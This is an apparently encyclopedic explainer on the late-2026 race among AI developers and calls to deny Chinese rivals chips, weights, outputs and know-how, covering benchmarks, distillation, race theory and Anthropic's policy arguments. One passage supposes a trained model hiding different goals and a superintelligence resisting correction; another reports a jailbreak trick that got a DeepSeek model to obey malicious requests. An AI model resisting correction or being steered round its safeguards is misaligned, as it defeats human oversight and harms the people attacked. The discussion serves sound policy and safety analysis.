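# Competition between AI developers and calls for governments to keep rivals from frontier technology

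## Who is racing, and what governments are asked to withhold

A small number of companies, called *developers* or labs, train *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Their competition is a *race* because being first, or even keeping up, brings a large reward in customers, investment and influence, so each developer's speed puts pressure on the rest. Several American developers have also asked the US government to help keep rivals, especially Chinese companies, from getting advanced chips, frontier models and those models' answers. Any policy with that purpose is a form of *denial*.

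The race and the requests both matter for AI safety because they affect how much time a developer has. A developer with a rival close behind may start *cutting corners*, which means doing less testing, safeguarding or safety research than it otherwise would. The usual measure of closeness is the *lead*, the number of months a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Supporters of denying rivals the technology expect it to lengthen the lead and so give the leader time to be careful. Opponents think it raises the stakes of the race or mainly protects the companies that ask for it.

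### The developers at the end of 2026

Three American companies lead: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) also train large models. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.AI (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen).

The gaps among the three American developers are small and change from week to week. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best entry had 50. Three weeks later, a newer Google model scored 60, more than October's leader, but ranked third. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model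 in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second, at about 62, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model 65. Other tests reverse the order at the top. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

Chinese developers are further behind. Most of them publish their models' source code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download.

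*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so the strongest model a company can run on its own machines now comes from China. The 93 days equal Anthropic's lead only if Moonshot gains the remaining 31 points as fast as Anthropic did. The comparison also excludes private models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with those.

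Government testers have found longer gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives an overall gap of four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

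In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how this shocked American policymakers, who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A week later UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On average, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5.

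How a model compares with its rivals can depend heavily on the choice of test. On 24 October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had passed GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Three days later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, and K3.1 Pro scored 11 points below Astra. K3.1 Pro may have dropped because its makers had tuned it to public tests. But the new version also added scientific research tasks, on which K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Astra 63%, so a real weakness in science could explain part of the drop. Taken together, the 2026 measurements suggest a gap of roughly three to eight months, with hacking and science towards the longer end.

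### Two races

"The AI race" usually refers either to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing for the same customers, investors and researchers under the same laws, or to the United States and China competing for economic and military strength. In the second race, each country's companies count as national assets.

A measure that changes one of these races may not affect the other. If Moonshot lost all its chips tomorrow, OpenAI would still be three points behind Anthropic and still be rushing. An agreement among the American companies to test for longer would not bind Moonshot.

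In the autumn of 2026 the US government dealt with the two races in opposite ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." There was no similar accord with China. Within days of the White House signing, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety.

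Almost all calls to deny rivals technology concern the race between states. Calls for chip controls and for penalties on copying target Chinese companies, and calls for help with security target foreign spies as well as ordinary thieves. A developer relies on secrecy and employment contracts against a competitor in the same city. But the race between states overlaps with the race between companies. According to Axios, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and beat it in a general ranking of text models. A company that asks Washington to act against Moonshot for national security reasons is also asking it to act against a cheaper product.

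### Four things to withhold

**Chips.** Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Governments can restrict their sale through *export controls*, laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. These laws suit chips because chips are physical objects that very few factories can make. But a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a third country. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November 2026. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes the new restrictions as covering access to overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*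 (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely.

**Model weights.** Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk. A thief who copies such a file from a closed developer gets the whole model without paying for its training. Preventing this is mostly the developer's responsibility. It can give few people access, encrypt the weights, and limit how fast data can leave the building. Governments can add intelligence warnings and prosecutions. None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers give the file away and, as AISI points out, can never take it back.

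**Model outputs.** Anyone with an account can question a closed model and save its answers, and a rival can train on them. Developers respond by banning accounts and making technical changes. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, now restricts users from editing a conversation's history, a trick that can expose the model's reasoning. Legal penalties would require government action. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) asks Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the executive to put the Chinese labs involved on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not send controlled goods without a licence. Zhou wrote that the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer on these grounds by mid-October 2026.

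**Know-how and staff.** Much of what a developer knows is not written down, such as which training methods failed, which data helped, and how to keep a large run from collapsing. Rivals can learn it when a researcher publishes it or changes jobs, so developers publish less and have staff sign confidentiality agreements. Know-how is the only thing American developers withhold from each other as much as from China. They can do little to stop staff from leaving, because California, where most of them have their headquarters, does not enforce non-compete clauses. Governments can use visa rules to limit who has access, and US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

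### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of that model's abilities. Suppose a company wants a small model that solves school algebra. It writes 50,000 problems, sends each one to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the worked solutions. For 3x + 5 = 20, the teacher writes that 3x is 15, so x is 5.

The company then trains its own model, the student, on these problems and solutions. At each step of a saved solution, the student predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more probable. The student may give "15" a probability of 2% at first and 95% after many adjustments. If the problems vary enough, it learns the method and can solve equations that were never on the list. The student has no access to the teacher's weights and learns only from the answers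 the teacher gave. The company saves money because someone else has already paid to produce a model that gives good answers.

Developers routinely distill their own models, with a large, expensive one as the teacher and a small, fast one as the product. Hansen's description of distillation as something a company does through false accounts fits the disputed cases but is too narrow as a definition, because the technique doesn't require deception. The dispute is about permission, because leading American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale, and the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot in particular, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. Such accusations are hard to prove from outside, since a rival's question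 meant to train a student model can look just like a customer's.

### What safety work costs, and when it pays

Testing a model before release takes time. Staff and sometimes outsiders try to get it to help with a cyberattack or deceive its users, and a bad result can send it back for more training. Many developers also publish a *safety framework*, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. A model that reaches a new level can't be released until those safeguards exist. A 30-day delay would use up about a third of the 93-day gap between Kimi and the Claude model it has matched, and could decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI is first.

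Safeguards also burden developers after release, because filters that check requests and replies use computing power, slow the answers down and sometimes turn away honest customers. Safety research needs the same chips and many of the same people as the next model. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, will see much of the know-how that the developer is trying to keep from rivals. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of model capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Proposals for pacing usually involve several companies at once, because a company that slows down alone loses ground.

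Some safety work is commercially worthwhile. A business that uses a model to handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions and indicates when it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, and found that this hallucination rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Avoiding such guesses counts for 5% of the Intelligence Index, so a developer that lowers the rate gets a more trustworthy product and a better ranking.

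The incentive is much weaker where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A model that refuses to break into a network protects the network's owner, who is not the buyer. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks, yet developers were still greatly impressed by it. Customers may even prefer a product with fewer safeguards. Amazon (2026) says it released Ergo's weights because customers want control over their AI. A developer cannot monitor or ban a customer who runs a model on private machines.

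### Timeline

- **April 2018:** OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that nears human-level AI first, and to help it.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and commercial competition speeds up.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first safety framework.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model about four months behind the frontier.
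- **February 2026:** Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- **September 2026:** Six American companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- **November 2026:** The US Commerce Department tightens Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad.
- **December 2026:** Amazon releases Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model.

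## The view that the race itself is the danger

Some researchers think the existence of an AI race matters more than who wins it. They expect companies and governments that fear coming second to take risks they would otherwise refuse, and many of those risks fall on everyone, including the winner. University researchers and OpenAI staff developed much of this position between 2017 and 2019, well before ChatGPT. Its current defenders apply it mainly to the rivalry between the United States and China.

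### Race talk, racing and winning

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, is an early statement of the view. It considers the risks of describing AI as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. They thought the competition was real, since industry labs were vying for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

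Talk of a race can do harm by itself, because it can start one. If American officials believe that China is racing to build superhuman AI, they have a reason to fund a similar effort. Chinese officials then see that effort and respond to it, so a belief that was false at first comes true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same warning from contributors to a collection of Cambridge essays, who think the arms-race framing gets its power less from being accurate than from being able to fulfil itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal was far more modest than racing to build superhuman machines, but American technology and defence circles took notice at once.

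An actual race gives competitors a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the chance of armed conflict. Harm could also follow if somebody wins. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) count the undermining of liberal democracy among the dangers of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Even if such a system worked as intended, whoever alone controlled it would face few checks on their power.

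These harms are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can worsen another. A government that gave one careful developer a lead that no rival could overcome might end the rush, but it would also make the dangers of a single winner more likely. As a remedy, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked how researchers might describe the rush to build powerful AI differently to encourage collaboration.

### Why a careful company might still cut corners

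The classic account of the race between companies is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI, one of those companies, as their affiliation. The paper argues that safety can become a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

The argument starts from the ordinary reasons companies make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators impose rules. Each of these pressures is weaker for AI. A customer can't inspect a neural network for hidden faults, and even its makers struggle to predict its failures. Many of the people harmed will never have bought the product. A big enough disaster would also cost more than the company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less.

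If one of several competing companies moves people from testing to training to release sooner, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to do the same. Once they all have, each has roughly the same place in the race as before, but a more dangerous product. Drug companies also gain a great deal from being first. Askell and colleagues argue that these companies avoid this outcome because regulation, liability and the market have raised the minimum level of safety they can get away with.

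This argument assumes that being first is an advantage. The three authors concede that it may not be, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast. It also applies to a race with no end point, because developers trying only to stay ahead face the same pressure as long as the leaders are close together.

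They express the choice as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability, in one company's eyes, that its rival will be careful. Let *a* be what the company gains if both are careful, *b* what it gains if it alone is careful, *c* what it gains if it alone rushes, and *d* what it gains if both rush. Being careful is the better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

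In an invented example where *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 1, the company should be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If *b* rises to 0.5, so that being careful alone hurts less, 34% is enough. But if *b* stays at 0 and *c*, the reward for rushing alone, rises to 5, rushing is better whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

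Each letter corresponds to one of the paper's five conditions for cooperation. Companies are more likely to be careful when they trust each other more, when they gain more from all being careful, when they lose less by being careful alone, when they gain less by rushing alone, and when it would be worse for all of them if everyone rushed. Cooperation is harder between close competitors because saving a little time can change who comes first, which raises *c*.

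The paper recommends working on those conditions. Companies should correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict, and do joint research on problems such as proving that a system behaves as specified. They should open more of their work to outside scrutiny through visits, bug bounties and explanations of release decisions. Companies that behave well should be rewarded, for example with early access to the newest computing power. None of this requires companies to stop competing on products. The paper also warns that voluntary schemes vary in quality. The American nuclear industry's scheme has been more successful than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators who ignore it.

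### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had already made an unusual commitment of this kind in its April 2018 charter. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

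Askell and colleagues cite the promise as a way for companies to avoid a harmful rush when the leaders are close. In their inequality, the promise raises *b* for the other side, because a careful leader could spend another six months on testing without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. OpenAI also supported the broader argument in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which called industry cooperation instrumental to making AI safe and beneficial.

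OpenAI has not yet stood aside for any rival. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, would be an obvious candidate, yet OpenAI still competes with it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to building AGI. For the same reason, rivals could hardly have predicted when the promise would apply, so it did little to reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

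### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (Institute for Global Affairs, 2024) recounts how Americans began to fear that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles, and how John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close this "missile gap". Many experts shared the fear. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at the research institute RAND, recalled that his colleagues believed they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent" (quoted by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

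The Soviet Union was not racing the United States to build missiles. It had decided against a large missile build-up in 1958, Belfield writes in *Are you really in a race?*, and satellite photographs confirmed this in 1961. By Ellsberg's later account, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles ready to fire and the United States had about forty. Belfield sees the same mistake in the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German atomic bomb, although Germany decided in 1942 not to mount a comparable effort. In both cases, he argues, well-meaning people mainly sped up their own side's development of a dangerous technology.

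Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) found that after the missile gap had passed, American officials regularly underestimated how many offensive weapons the Soviets would build, even as the belief spread that they always overestimated. Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified, and they recommend gathering as much intelligence as possible about the rival and judging it soberly.

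The comparison with AI works better for intentions than for capabilities. Anyone can check whether Chinese developers can build strong models by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro and testing it. But testing it can't show whether the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. A company selling cheap coding assistance, with models three months behind Anthropic's, would look much the same either way.

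### The triple risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the fullest recent restatement of the case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), which addresses the United States in particular. They think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, because AI systems already help to build their successors and better systems would help more. A country that expects the first superintelligence to bring global dominance has a strong motive to race, but they argue that racing would expose it to three risks.

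At most one side can win an AI race, and it may not be the United States. If Washington provokes a contest that China had not intended to enter, it may bring about the defeat it fears.

The race could also start a war. Armed forces that hurry AI into service leave people less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let machines decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments can each believe that they are stronger. And a country that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens. Rendall and colleagues are fairly cautious about this last step, noting that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extremely dangerous for the attacker. They still think a government might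 risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

Finally, everyone could lose control of the technology. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but they can't easily see why a model behaves that way. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, so a model may act differently once it is in use. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals could resist correction even without ill will towards people.

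A race would give developers less time to solve this problem and would draw money and researchers away from it. It would also give more influence to the least careful competitor. Suppose ten developers honestly try to judge whether a system is safe. If nine hold back but the tenth wrongly judges it safe and goes ahead, the caution of the other nine achieves nothing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials might accept even a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

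The evidence for this last risk is weaker than the language used to describe it suggests. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measures opinion, and the paper also quotes a review from the same year that found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. The case for caution depends as much on how bad the outcome would be as on how likely it is.

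Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a race defeats its own purpose, because the belief that makes racing attractive also makes it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, rivals have every reason to attack a country that is about to build it, and that country has every reason to skimp on safety. They conclude that governments face a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented numbers above, rushing alone is worth 3 to each government rather than 5, so both would prefer shared restraint and would rush only out of fear that the other might. If this is right, reassurance and inspection could be enough to stop the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the prize may be smaller than racers suppose, since it is doubtful that the winner could completely dominate the losers.

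Whether China is racing at all remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say China is not obviously acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. Their claim covers only China's public statements and actions, and a secret programme would leave few public traces.

### Why denial could make the race worse

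Not everyone who holds this view opposes every export control, but the view gives several reasons to expect that keeping technology from a rival will cause trouble.

A government that withholds chips to stay ahead gives its rival reason to fear being behind. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that if China takes the threat of Western domination through AI seriously, it may act pre-emptively. Rendall and colleagues treat Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. By that standard, the November 2026 restrictions on Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power are a step towards a race.

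Another danger of the race is secrecy, because a developer that wants to keep its methods from Beijing must also keep them from outside researchers and the public. Rendall and colleagues expect this to weaken public debate about the dangers. Secrecy would also leave each government guessing about the other's progress, as American analysts had to guess about Soviet missiles before they had satellite photographs.

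The loss of cooperation may be the greatest harm of a race. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want governments to share safety methods even with opponents. They point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also want Chinese experts included in the existing international forums on AI safety. Such exchanges require some trust, and Askell and colleagues describe how each side's trust depends on the other's, so that when one visibly loses confidence, the other has reason to do the same.

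These predictions come from theory and history, and they don't establish that Chinese developers became less careful or less willing to talk after the first American chip controls of October 2022. Askell and colleagues also say that corner-cutting gets worse when rivals are close, and an earlier mathematical model of the race has the same result. They add that a leader far ahead in a continuing race has less reason to trade safety for speed. Holding Chinese companies back could therefore relieve some of the pressure on American developers while destroying trust between the two governments. Which effect would be larger depends on how much of that pressure comes from China.

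### Is AI like a weapon at all?

The main objection to this view is that it relies too much on comparisons with arms races. A missile has one purpose, and its value depends largely on what the enemy has. AI is a general commercial technology that people use to write software, answer customers and design medicines, and a country can benefit from it without being first. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI with cars, noting that the United States doesn't base its car policy on beating China to a finish line. The essay argues that talk of an AI race makes sense only under special assumptions, such as that AI will suddenly compress a great deal of technological progress into a short time, or that someone must learn to make AI safe before a dangerous system appears.

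Military spending seems to support the objection. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for about 1% of the US defence budget. He prefers to speak of an "adoption competition", in which armed forces compete to use AI well. The figure is good evidence against an arms race in the traditional sense of rival military budgets. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of frontier development, because private companies pay for most of that.

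One reply is that the argument does not depend on weapons. Askell and colleagues wrote about companies selling products, and the collective action problem they describe arises whenever someone gains by being first while others bear part of the harm. If the objection succeeds, it gives less reason to fear war and domination, but the collective action problem remains.

Katja Grace, who also studies the future of AI, agrees that the arms race analogy is poor but draws the opposite lesson. She wrote in TIME that one side in a classic arms race could in theory get ahead and win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. A country could therefore lose because it rushed. Whether rushing makes sense depends on facts the analogy obscures, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one side's safety work protects the other, and how bad it is to come second.

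Grace returned to the point in *AI as a trojan horse race*, where she distinguishes between a situation where many people are moving fast and one where moving fast is the best selfish strategy. Developers often defend the risks they impose on others by saying that their rivals will never slow down. Grace argues that this defence holds only if the incentives reward speed, which can't be inferred just from seeing everyone move fast.

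## The view that careful developers in democracies must lead and rivals be held back

Supporters of this view also think a close race is dangerous, but they want governments to widen the lead of developers in democracies by keeping frontier technology from China. They think that with a large enough lead, these developers could stop to fix an unsafe model without losing first place. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued for this in essays, policy papers and testimony to Congress since January 2025.

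### The argument in five steps

1. Powerful AI will decide the balance of power between states.
2. Authoritarian states must not have it first.
3. Computing power is where they are weakest.
4. A secure lead gives the leader time to be careful.
5. Governments should therefore protect the lead.

Amodei defines powerful AI as systems that outperform almost all people at almost everything, running in such numbers that he calls them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines a country of 100 million such geniuses. Its government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production and weapons research, and still have most of them left. He thinks an opponent three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that even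 equal AI might not mean equal power, because China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses. And since AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

The fear of authoritarian states rests on the observation that dictatorships need police, censors and soldiers, some of whom refuse orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes how AI could replace these people with drone swarms that follow every citizen and software that reads every message for signs of disloyalty. He singles out China because it combines an autocratic government, an existing surveillance state and the world's second-strongest AI industry. He also lists democratic governments and AI companies among the possible abusers of AI, and wants legal limits on both.

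Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect other countries from an AI-armed autocracy, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He expects defences against drones and hacking to work only for a country whose own AI is comparably strong.

China has plenty of electricity, engineers and factories. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China added more than ten times as much net generating capacity as the United States in 2024. But China is behind in chips. According to Chhabra's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers probably make about a hundred times as many of them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as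 much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Amodei wrote his January 2025 essay in response to DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to refute this step of the argument because a Chinese company had come close to the American frontier at low cost. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model was to be expected from some company. He also argued that such savings don't reduce the demand for chips. In his example, a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train. A discovery that doubles efficiency would cut the cost to $5 million, but companies spend the savings on training a better model. Each chip therefore becomes more valuable, which Amodei saw as a reason to guard chips more closely.

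DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide a trade of that size, but not the millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars, that powerful AI would need. He expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, it and the United States would both have powerful AI, creating a "bipolar" world. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* objected that these aren't the only choices. The researchers who see the race itself as the danger would add shared restraint as another option.

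### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

Amodei linked chip controls to safety most clearly in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. He said that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. A country can stay ahead by going faster, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding its rival back with chip controls, which widen the gap without using up that time. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

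In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wanted to use the extra time for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He thought a lead of one or two years could determine whether a working "AI MRI" existed before powerful AI did. He has since become more confident that developers would use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in ways worth studying, but that current models provide rich evidence about what goes wrong.

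Anthropic's *2028* paper presents the choice as two scenarios. In the good one, governments close the gaps in their chip controls and suppress distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match the abilities of the newest 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, smuggled chips, rented computing power and distillation allow Chinese models to stay within a few months of American ones. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and its cheap models spread through poorer countries.

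Anthropic expects that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that Chinese developers are already less careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies lead, but they don't show that those companies would use a longer lead to become more careful.

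In its paper, Anthropic also predicts that talks with China about AI safety will go best when the United States has a large advantage, because a lead gives Washington something to bargain with. But a wide lead could equally convince Beijing that it must catch up before it agrees to anything. Rendall and colleagues expect the reverse of Anthropic's prediction, because a rival that fears domination has less reason to trust anyone.

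Late 2026 looks like the bad scenario if judged only by the size of the lead, with the best Chinese models roughly three to eight months behind. Developers in democracies do not yet have a lead large enough to allow for caution, and supporters of this view are asking governments to create one.

### What governments are asked to do

Between January 2025 and June 2026, Amodei and Anthropic asked the US government, and in some cases its allies, to:

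- **Withhold advanced chips, including some below the very best.** Amodei called for a ban on Nvidia's H20, a chip better suited to running models than to training them. In July 2025, after the Trump administration reversed course and allowed H20 sales, Anthropic asked it to keep the controls. Chhabra later opposed sales of the more powerful H200.
- **Withhold the machines that make chips.** This includes parts and repairs. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan should match the American rules.
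- **Close the ways around the controls.** Governments should spend more on catching smugglers and stop Chinese developers from renting controlled chips abroad.
- **Act against distillation.** Congress should make clear that it is illegal to harvest a model's outputs through fraudulent accounts. The government should punish Chinese developers that do so and help American developers share evidence.
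- **Restrict access to frontier models.** The restriction would cover companies with headquarters in China and would apply to every American developer.
- **Promote American AI abroad.** Governments should encourage exports of American chips and models, and agree with allies on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI.
- **Regulate developers at home.** Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

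In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turns the list into a foreign policy by proposing a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. He calls two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI, defend each other, reject AI-powered repression, and help each other through job losses. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries once they met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. China could join too, but its government would have to give up much of its current surveillance.

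Amodei has said that he wants to prevent military dominance, not to keep medicine and other benefits from anyone. He told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for work on cancer drugs or cleaner energy while blocking questions about weapons. Anthropic moved further from that idea in September 2025, when it extended its ban on users in China to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Chhabra defended the ban by arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the intelligence services and cooperate with the army. That is a serious security argument, but a ban by nationality also excludes people doing cancer research.

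### The race to the top

Besides denying frontier technology to rivals abroad, Amodei wants what he calls a *race to the top* among companies at home. When a successful company adopts a safeguard, its competitors have to match it. This is the reverse of the corner-cutting that Askell and colleagues described.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this works in recruitment. When a sought-after researcher chooses Anthropic over another developer because of a responsible practice Anthropic has adopted, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and press coverage sometimes have the same effect. Safety techniques can also spread more directly, because competitors can read and use published methods.

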